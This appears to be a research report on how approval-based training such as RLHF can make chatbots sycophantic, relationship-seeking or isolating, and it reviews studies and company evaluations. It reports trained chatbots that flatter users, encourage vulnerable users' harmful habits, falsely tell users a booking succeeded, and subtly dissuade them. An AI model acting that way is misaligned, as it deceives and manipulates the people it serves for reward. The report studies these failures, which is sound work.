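In RLHF, developers are looking for the model that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

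average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the probabilities of the model's replies from their starting values, and is zero if nothing has changed. The larger β is, the less the KL penalty counts and the more strongly training can change the model.

This problem has an exact solution. For any message, each possible reply ends up with the probability:

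starting probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here exp(z) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power z, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. On this account, training only changes how likely the model is to write replies it could already have written, making high-scoring ones more common and the rest less common. The starting model can already write like a jealous lover or a friend who always advises a breakup, so some of its replies will draw users away from other people before anyone rates them.

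Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this solution to work out when training makes a behaviour more common. They proved that the change in how often the model shows the behaviour is:

Cov(behaviour, exp(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the starting model's replies, is positive if replies that show the behaviour have a higher average exp(β × reward) than replies that don't. Since Z is always positive, the behaviour increases exactly when the covariance is positive. Shapira and his co-authors wrote about agreement with users' false beliefs. Their theorem holds for any behaviour that can be scored in a reply, but applying it to isolating replies is this report's own step.

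Suppose that 10% of the starting model's replies to the woman are isolating, that these score 1.0 while the others score 0.5, and that β is 2. After training, the isolating share is:

(0.1 × e²) / (0.1 × e² + 0.9 × e¹) ≈ 0.23

A lead of half a point means that raters pick the isolating reply about 62% of the time, so a fairly mild preference has more than doubled the share of isolating replies. With β at 6, the same preference would raise the share to 69%. If we swap the scores, so that the isolating replies get 0.5 and the others 1.0, the share falls from 10% to about 4% when β is 2. Which way training pushes depends on what raters prefer, and that is an empirical question.

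Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average than corrections for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new replies and kept only the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, as they had predicted. The same test would be harder to run on replies about a boyfriend, because there are no established correct answers to check them against.

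Average scores can mislead when β is large, because the exponential gives unusually high-scoring replies much more weight than typical ones. Suppose the isolating replies all score 1 and the frank ones score 0, except for one frank reply in twenty that is so perceptive it scores 3. With β at 1, the isolating share rises from 10% to 13%. With β at 2, it falls below 4%, because most replies are now the perceptive frank ones. A rare but very moving isolating reply, such as a declaration of love, could raise the isolating share in the same way.

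These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data on raters' choices and perfect optimisation, neither of which developers have. Companies also train on many things besides ratings, although Sharma and colleagues describe human feedback as still central.

### Why isolating replies might score higher

Users rate a reply within seconds, before they can see any harm it causes. If a chatbot agrees with a woman in January that her boyfriend is selfish, she feels better at once and gives the reply a thumbs up. That rating still counts if she has broken up with him by March and regrets it. The thumbs ratings that Sharma's team examined are consistent with this. Users were more likely than usual to approve of conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions, but less likely to approve when they had already acted on Claude's words,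 which they often regretted.

The boyfriend doesn't rate the replies, so one that misjudges him lowers the reward only if the woman minds. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the broader point that training for each user's satisfaction leaves effects on other people mostly invisible.

People who stop using a chatbot also stop rating it. Someone who finds a clingy chatbot creepy will delete it, perhaps after one thumbs down, while someone who enjoys the attention may keep approving of it for a year. The ratings will then increasingly come from people who like clingy replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) points to a similar loop, in which flattery makes people trust and rely on a chatbot more, and their positive feedback then trains it to flatter.

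It may also matter whether the person rating a reply is the person who asked for it. A woman who is quarrelling with her boyfriend has a stake in the reply that a paid rater doesn't. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate the replies to their own messages than when others rate them. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, training on thumbs up in the app is riskier than training on paid raters' choices.

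Even if most users prefer frank replies, a minority who don't could be enough to cause trouble. The formula applies separately to each message, given the conversation before it, so training can push a chatbot in opposite directions for different users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one set-up, the model acted as a therapist and some users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. Another AI supplied the ratings, and the researchers had written hints into the vulnerable users' backgrounds that they were gullible or over-dependent. The experiment therefore shows that this can happen, but not how often.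 Real users give such hints too, though. For example, a lonely man who confides in a chatbot is quite likely to mention his loneliness.

Training could reward a chatbot for isolating users even if nobody at the company wants that. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour whenever that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training, whatever its designers intended. They add that training over longer periods gives a system more opportunities to influence people. If training rewards a chatbot for one reply at a time, the user having fewer friends next month doesn't raise its reward, so training reinforces isolating replies only if people like them. If a company instead rewarded it for how often users came back over a year, leaving them with nobody else to talk to could raise its reward.

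### Why they might score lower

People often take a problem to a particular friend because she will tell them when they are wrong. Williams and colleagues accept that in real therapy-like conversations, many users may rate a difficult truth above approval of something they know is bad for them. Twelve participants in the interview study *Generative Confidants* (2026) worried about AI that tells people what they want to hear. One described a loop in which using AI isolates people and feeling isolated makes them use it more. Someone worried about flattery might well rate a flattering reply lower, provided they noticed the flattery.

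Most people would also dislike a chatbot that resented their friends, so openly possessive replies should score badly. But training acts on each reply's own score, so a low score for possessive replies doesn't discourage milder ones that have the same effect. Suppose that 1% of the starting replies are possessive and score −1, 9% politely take the woman's side against her boyfriend and score 1.0, and the other 90% score 0.5. With β at 2, the possessive replies fall to almost zero, while those taking her side rise to 21%.

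Some evidence from a real product suggests that training on approval can reward a chatbot for ending conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained versions of its assistant partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to a reply. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. The version trained most heavily on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tended to leave a heart at the end of a chat, so the reward model had learned to give higher scores to replies that ended the chat, including one that said goodbye to a user who had just said hello.

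In another of their examples, a user is having a bad day. A reply that ended with a list of places to find support scored higher than one that ended by asking what was on the user's mind. If that held more generally, approval training would favour pointing people towards other help, which is close to the opposite of isolating them.

Meta's result is only partly reassuring. Ending a chat doesn't mean the user will turn to a friend, and Han and colleagues treated the goodbyes as a fault to limit. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be using the product a week later. A company that rewarded return visits directly would be less likely to get a chatbot that says goodbye.

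The opposing effects could also roughly cancel out. Sharma's team wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to make users' judgements or decisions for them, then used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 replies. This selection did not much change how common the worrying replies were. The reward model had learned to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have had a different effect.

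### Drawing people away by comparison

A developer could remove every isolating reply and still end up with a chatbot that draws people away from each other. The chatbot might speak fairly of a user's boyfriend, suggest she ring her sister and say goodnight without fuss. It might also be patient and cheerful every evening, because raters like those qualities and training makes them more common. At Meta, heart reactions rose most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the most visible change in the replies was a more positive, bubbly tone. The user may come to prefer the chatbot to her tired sister, even though a search of its transcripts would find no isolating replies.

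Zhang and colleagues raised this possibility in their study of Character.AI but did not test it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) have since come close to testing it in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that agreed with users, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Over three weeks, participants with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about matters such as their relationships and habits.

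People given the agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those given the neutral one, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of about 0.20 standard deviations. People with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but with the agreeable chatbot this gap was only 0.13 points. The smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction, whereas feeling understood by the chatbot did not account for it on its own. People seem to have judged their friends partly by comparing them with the AI. This explanation is less certain than the difference in satisfaction, because the researchers randomised which chatbot people used but not how understood they felt.

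Agreeable replies could instead have turned participants against people they knew. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people and found that one conversation with the agreeable chatbot about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more. This supports the comparison explanation but doesn't rule out isolating replies. In the three-week study, the agreeable chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other two chatbots' advice. The researchers had also chosen topics in which users were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, and twelve such conversations might make users blame others more even though a single conversation did not.

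Participants with the agreeable chatbot spent no less time with other people, so if comparison does reduce contact, it had not done so within three weeks. It may reduce confiding first. In another of the team's experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot, then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the agreeable one expected that making that person understand would take slightly more effort, and were more inclined to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Someone who feels this way might still go to her sister's for dinner but not mention the trouble she is having with her boyfriend.

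## What users prefer and what models learn from it

After three weeks with an agreeable chatbot, people were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, but they did not rate the chatbot badly. This matters because training on approval ratings makes a kind of reply more common only when raters like it. Several experiments show which replies people like, and a few show what a model learns from their ratings.

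### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues first measured how often AI sides with its users. They gave 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, messages in which people described something they had done or were considering. On average, the models endorsed the user's action 49% more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum's members had judged to be in the wrong, but the models still endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time. Strangers on Reddit may judge more harshly than a friend would, but the researchers reached similar conclusions using paid crowdworkers' judgements instead.

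They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of messages with a chatbot, which was randomly assigned to endorse or disapprove of what they had done. Those who got the endorsement were about 25% more convinced that they had been right. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a drop of half a point on a seven-point scale. The effects were roughly two to three times as large in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people were less invested in them.

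The endorsing replies were isolating because they made people less willing to make up with a friend, yet participants liked them. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and said they would be about 13% more likely to return with a similar question. A company that trained its chatbot on those ratings would have rewarded it for discouraging apologies.

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply was warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike. The tone made no significant difference to how much the reply swayed people. In the other experiment, they told some participants that a person had written the reply. Participants rated the supposed person more highly than the AI, but endorsement swayed them just as much when they thought it came from the AI. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point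 of view, which may be a large part of why they swayed people.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot. When the researchers tried neutral replies, participants often took them as approval, so the experiments compared endorsing replies with frank, disapproving ones. Some of the difference may therefore come from frank replies making people more willing to apologise than if they had asked nobody. The researchers also measured intentions rather than later behaviour. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had received the frank reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the endorsing one. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than answering on a rating scale, but the researchers did not check whether any friendships recovered. They mention displacement of human relationships as a possible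 risk but did not measure it.

### A chatbot that tries to build a bond

People may also approve of relationship-seeking behaviour, which means replies that build a bond, such as by claiming feelings or showing personal investment in the user. Kirk and colleagues tested this in the trials that followed their survey of UK adults. They used a steering vector to create versions of a chatbot that differed in how relationship-seeking their replies were and in as little else as possible.

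A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers that each change them a little before it picks the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model towards some trait. To find theirs, the researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They then ran Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model with:

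new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

With λ at 0, the model behaves as usual. At 1 it is as warm and personal as the researchers allowed in the trials, and at −1 it is cold and formal. A model given written instructions such as "be distant" instead will often still act like a close friend if a user asks it to. The steered model hardly changed when the researchers simulated such requests.

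In the main trial, 1,996 people talked to one of five versions, with λ between −1 and 1, for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Half discussed personal matters and half discussed UK policy. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The total of 3,534 participants includes the few who signed up for the main trial but never started.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions a little less engaging with each session and the relationship-avoiding ones a little more. A company that compares the two in single conversations, as developers usually do, will therefore overestimate how much its users will enjoy the relationship-seeking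 version a month later. Ratings collected after a month would still have favored the relationship-seeking versions, but by a smaller margin.

The question a company asks its users also matters. Participants did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the others, at the start or later on. Training on answers to "Was this helpful?" might therefore do little to reinforce relationship-seeking, while training on answers to "Did you enjoy this?" would reinforce it a good deal.

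As the warmer versions lost some of their appeal, people became more attached. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers called separation distress. It was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions, and it grew over the month in every group, slightly faster with the warmer versions. Most of the growth came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Meanwhile, participants felt less understood by the AI. About 23% of them showed signs of wanting the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of an avoiding one, one more would show this pattern. The statistical evidence for that estimate is modest, with a p-value of 0.025 on a one-sided test.

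The researchers detected no lasting benefit to participants from any of this, and no sign that it cut them off from others. The relationship-seeking versions changed a combined measure of loneliness and social ties by 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). If bond-building replies quickly isolated people, users of the warmest versions should have ended the month with weaker ties than users of the coldest. However, participants spent ten minutes a day with the AI, much less than a devoted Replika user does. Everyone in the trial also used an AI, so we can't tell how either group would have fared without one.

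Participants' enjoyment and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth (λ around 0.5) and fell when the model became more effusive. Training a model on user approval would therefore probably produce a chatbot with about the level of warmth that makes people most attached, rather than one that constantly declares its love.

Released models seem to have been moving towards that point. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the typical 2025 model behaved much like their steered Llama with λ at 0.28. We would expect this rise if companies had been training on approval, but also if they had decided that friendlier products sell.

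Rewarding warmth may also make models more sycophantic. The researchers trained their vector on bond-building, yet as they raised λ from −1.5 to 1.5, sycophantic answers on a standard test rose from 37% to 89%. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. Raters who reward a chatbot for comforting an unhappy man may therefore also make it more likely to agree that his brother has treated him badly, even if none of them wanted it to take sides.

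### Training on real people's ratings

These trials show what people like, but Cheng's team and Kirk's team set their chatbots' behaviour themselves rather than training them on participants' approval. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did train on approval, using ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave in 2023 to replies from 21 models. The researchers trained one version of a small Llama model on everyone's pooled ratings, and another that also adapted to each person. Two years later, 530 of the original raters talked to both versions, to the model as it was before this training, and to a version that had only a written description of them. They did not know which was which. The topics included their own emotional wellbeing.

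People preferred the versions trained on ratings by about 4 to 6 points out of 100. An AI that scored the replies rated those versions 0.50 points more sycophantic and 0.63 points more relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. This is good evidence that approval training causes both increases, since the pooled version differed from the original only in having learned from the ratings. Meta had already trained the original on approval, so these increases came on top of any effects of that earlier training.

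The increases are small, and people approved of better things too. The researchers estimated how many rating points went with each extra point of a trait, taking the other traits and the length of the reply into account. Multiplying that by how much training changed the trait gives a rough idea of what each one contributed:

| Trait | Change after training | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
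|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

On these figures, replying to the person's actual situation instead of offering platitudes earned slightly more approval than sycophancy and relationship-seeking combined. The middle column rests on correlations, so a sycophantic reply may have scored well partly because it was better in some unmeasured way. Approval training rewards a mixture of qualities, which unfortunately includes flattery.

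Adapting the model to each individual added only about 1.5 points to the rating, so most of what the model learned was common to raters around the world. However, an average across 530 people may not show how a model behaves with a handful of them.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues designed their 2024 experiment to find out what happens with that handful. It imitates a company that keeps retraining its chatbot on thumbs up and thumbs down. In each round, the chatbot replies to many messages, and another AI, playing the person who wrote each message, rates the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers count the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then train the chatbot to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. They repeat this with the retrained chatbot until the ratings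 stop improving.

The original chatbot had already been through safety training and gave sensible advice in almost every case. In the therapy setting, where some simulated users rewarded it for encouraging bad habits, it learned to do so within a few rounds. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medication from work to sell was more like a temporary loan. In another setting, where users wanted to book tickets and could not see that the booking system had failed, it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Results were similar with Google's Gemma 2 models, which were up to three times as large.

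The chatbot used hints in users' profiles to single out the 2% of therapy users who rewarded bad advice. Because these hints might have made the task too easy, the researchers tried replacing them with a favourite colour. Users who rewarded bad advice owned red things, the rest owned blue things, and the chatbot learned to use the colour to tell them apart. In another version, the opening messages gave no clues, so the chatbot had to infer the type of user from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful replies to 75% of the users who rewarded them and to 20% of those who didn't. In a real product, a chatbot could use signs such as living alone or writing at three in the morning in the same way, if people who do so happen to reward different replies.

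The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the chatbot learned most of the harmful behaviour. It scored better on standard safety tests, however, so a company relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured. The researchers also had another AI remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly from the training data. This reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The other AI often missed this subtler tactic.

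Replies that isolate a user are often subtle in the same way. A filter could easily catch a chatbot that tells a woman to block all her friends, but it would have more trouble catching one that kindly asks whether she is sure she has the energy to see them tonight.

Social isolation was one of the twelve problems that Williams and colleagues gave their therapy users, along with drinking, theft, overspending and others. This is probably the closest any training experiment has come to the subject, but their main results combine all twelve problems. The researchers also decided in advance that these users would reward the chatbot for encouraging social withdrawal, so even a separate result would have shown only that a chatbot learns to encourage it when users reward it for doing so.

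The researchers also rewarded the chatbot over conversations of up to ten turns, because a system that plans further ahead might find more ways to influence people. It did not become noticeably more harmful, but the training was unstable, so the result is weak evidence of what better methods would produce.

Simulated users can be a misleading substitute for real ones. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each of their participants and repeat the whole experiment. GPT-4o ranked the models in the right order overall, but it picked an individual's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Unlike the simulated users, real people gave higher rankings to models that sought a relationship. In real conversations, sycophancy from either the person or the model tended to be followed by slightly more from the other, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic,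 the model's next reply became less so. A company that tested a companion only on simulated users could therefore miss both people's preference for models that seek a relationship and the way users and models reinforce each other's sycophancy.

### Companies that trained on their own users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

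The update had introduced a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The episode is good evidence that training on users' approval can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but we can't tell how much of the problem came from the new signal.

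Before the release, OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of them either. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

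Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, went further in a comment quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*. He called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. That may be too strict, since a thumbs down often does mean that an answer was wrong, and a company that ignored its users would lose that information. But the update shows that a signal can be useful in most conversations and still do harm when people are angry or upset.

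Some of what people disliked about ChatGPT that spring began before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's executives were already receiving strange emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A user who believes this has some reason to confide in ChatGPT rather than in a person, whatever it says about her friends. OpenAI's two accounts of the update don't discuss what the model told people about their friends or partners, so we don't know whether replies that isolate users became more common along with the flattery.

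Meta's experiment with heart reactions, in which the assistant learned to say goodbye too often, was a cleaner test of training on real approval because the versions differed only in how much weight the hearts had. Han and colleagues report that users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so the 28% increase amounted to roughly three more hearts per 10,000 replies. Training on these rare reactions still changed the assistant's tone for all users. The reward model also learned to give some proper refusals lower scores, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal. A chatbot that declines to call someone's boyfriend a narcissist after one anecdote may well face the same penalty.

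Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with AI friends and fictional characters, was already selecting replies for engagement rather than approval. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained on records of users' conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back and as bad if the conversation ended there. The chatbot was not retrained; it wrote several possible replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest.

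This is enough to change what people read. Suppose that one in ten of the chatbot's possible replies is a declaration of love and that the reward model always scores these highest. If the chatbot writes four replies each time, the user will see a declaration whenever at least one of the four contains one:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

A tenth of the candidates would become a third of what the user sees, although nothing about the chatbot itself has changed.

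In live tests, the method made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the number of returning users by more than 30%. The chatbot was a small model that would seem crude today, but the experiment showed early on that a company could keep people talking longer by selecting replies for that purpose. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer because they enjoy it. They did not report what kinds of replies the method selected or how the users were doing.

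A later study suggests what a reward for longer conversations might favour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of mostly heavy users and found that messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient also went with longer conversations. These messages may not have kept people talking, because someone who is falling in love with a chatbot will write to it a lot anyway. But a reward model trained on conversation length would score such messages highly either way.

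Williams and colleagues noticed that the two best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do something terrible involved Replika, which Jaswant Singh Chail used, and Chai. These are two of the few companies publicly known to optimise for user feedback. The researchers suggest that this training could have contributed to the Chai case, in which a man died by suicide. This is reasonable to suspect, but both apps also offered romantic and emotional conversation to people who were looking for it, which could explain the cases even if the training played no part. The paper's evidence about Replika's methods also dates from 2024, nearly three years after Chail went to Windsor.

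Developers are still working on training that takes account of whether people come back. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes experiments with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI. The researchers use a model to predict from a finished conversation how likely the user is to return, and they estimate how much the user is disclosing by counting the words in each of the user's messages. They say that getting users to return is not the goal in itself. Both measures are easy to defend in this setting, since a therapist can't help clients who never come back or never open up, but a man who returns every day because he has stopped talking to his wife would also score well on return and disclosure.

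### Does approval training reward isolation?

The evidence doesn't show that it does so systematically, but there is good support for a narrower claim about quarrels. People approve of replies that take their side, those replies leave them less willing to make up with the other person, and a model trained on real people's ratings becomes more sycophantic. Researchers have measured each of these steps with real participants, but in separate studies that aren't directly comparable. In PRISM-X, training raised sycophancy by half a point on a ten-point scale, whereas Cheng's participants talked to chatbots that either endorsed them or disapproved. A half-point increase might make people a little less ready to apologise, or the effect might be too small to detect.

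The case is weaker for replies that build a bond. Training on real ratings does make a model more relationship-seeking, and people who use such a model grow more attached to it. But using one for four weeks did not measurably weaken their ties to other people. Either that effect takes longer to appear, or it happens only to people who use a companion far more than ten minutes a day, or attachment to an AI interferes with friendships less than critics fear.

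There is almost no evidence that chatbots learn to leave out suggestions such as ringing a sister. If anything, Meta's example of the high-scoring reply that listed places to find support suggests the opposite. The evidence for the most worrying possibility, that a chatbot could learn to isolate only the few people who reward it for doing so, comes entirely from simulated users.

Nobody appears to have trained a model on real users' approval and then counted its isolating replies, let alone checked whether the people who used it saw less of their friends. The counting, at least, would not be difficult, because Kirk and colleagues have released the 8,473 conversations from PRISM-X, in which the same people talked about their values and emotional wellbeing with a model before and after it had learned from ratings. Another team could compare what the two versions told people about their partners,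 relatives and friends.

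## How present models talk about users' other relationships

Companies and outside researchers have tested released models for some kinds of replies that could isolate users from other people. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) includes the test closest to the case of a woman complaining about her boyfriend.

The study used a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, and filtering for unique users left about 639,000. In 37,657 of these, or about 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives, and 12% of those conversations were mainly about relationships. Another AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

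By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate for spirituality was even higher, at 38%, but fewer people asked about it. Relationships accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic guidance conversations:

0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09 ≈ 0.33

The problem is much smaller as a share of all Claude conversations, at about 0.18% (6% × 12% × 25%), or one in 550.

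The 25% also doesn't measure how often Claude's replies isolate users. Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, which could well turn a user against them. But it also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to, which might cause embarrassment but doesn't push anyone away from their friends. And if Claude comforted a woman for an hour without suggesting that she ring her sister, the grader would have had no reason to call that sycophantic.

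### Hearing one side of a quarrel

Suppose a woman tells Claude that her boyfriend went through her phone. He may be trying to control her, or he may have been looking for a photo she had promised to send him. A friend who had met him would have more evidence to judge by than Claude does. Claude could damage a decent relationship by calling him controlling, or help keep her with someone she is right to fear by suggesting an innocent explanation.

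Anthropic says that Claude shouldn't give a confident verdict on a one-sided account, for example by agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. The AI that grades Claude's replies has only the same account, so it can tell whether Claude was more certain than the account justified, but not whether Claude was right about the partner.

Users also pushed back on Claude more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic says this is because Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard to stay neutral when a user objects and Claude has heard only their side.

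The extra pushback explains very little on its own, however. If it had the same effect in every kind of conversation, it would raise the rate for relationships by only:

(0.21 − 0.15) × (18 − 9) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

The gap between relationships and the overall rate is 16 points. Either pushback sways Claude far more when the subject is a partner, or most of the gap has another cause. One obvious possible cause is that users' accounts are one-sided, since a question about a mortgage, for example, seldom requires Claude to judge an absent person's conduct.

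### Training Claude to hold its position

Anthropic's researchers identified how users pushed back, such as by criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial questions about relationships that followed these patterns. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each question, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed the company's written principles. Users' approval did not affect the grades.

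The researchers then ran what they call a stress test. They took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic, and gave a new model the first part of each as if it had written the earlier replies. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so it is harder for a model to change course after five messages agreeing that a user's boyfriend is selfish than at the start of a conversation.

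On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It also improved on other subjects, although the new training examples were all about relationships. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

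The drop from 25% to 12.5% comes from a stress test that used only conversations that had already gone wrong, so we can't infer the same drop in ordinary use. Anthropic also changed many other things between the two models and doesn't say how much the new examples contributed.

How sycophantic a model appears can depend heavily on the test. In an earlier stress test, Anthropic had its 4.5 models continue a broad set of older conversations. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic did not select only conversations where the older model had gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction. In simulated conversations that another AI led from the start, all three models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1.

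Haiku did best in the earlier stress test because Anthropic had trained it to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive. Anthropic reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks this explains Opus's low score. Opus did far better with older conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, responding appropriately in 91% of them. For suicide and self-harm, an appropriate response includes pointing people to a helpline, a professional or someone they trust where possible. It may be easier to train a model to suggest turning to other people in a crisis than to disagree with someone who is annoyed with a friend.

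### OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI has concentrated on how its models respond to people who are becoming attached to them. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, an AI grader checks whether a reply breaks the company's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the August version of GPT-5 complied with the company's standards in 50% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind, and the October version in 97%.

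The company chose conversations likely to draw out bad replies, so 50% doesn't mean that ChatGPT was failing in half of its conversations with attached users. This choice may also have exaggerated the improvement. If testers collect conversations that existing models handle badly, a new model that makes different mistakes will look better than the old ones even if it makes just as many.

Failures on the automated test fell by 94%, from 50% to 3%, but clinicians who compared replies by hand found a smaller improvement. They judged 507 replies to difficult conversations and found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o is older than the earlier model in the automated test. But the 3% failure rate depends on how an automated grader applied OpenAI's own rules, and clinicians might well object to more of the replies.

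They might also object to different ones. Across emotional reliance, suicide and other mental health conversations, two experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who decided by tossing coins would agree half the time, so 74%, the middle of that range, is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement:

(0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.48

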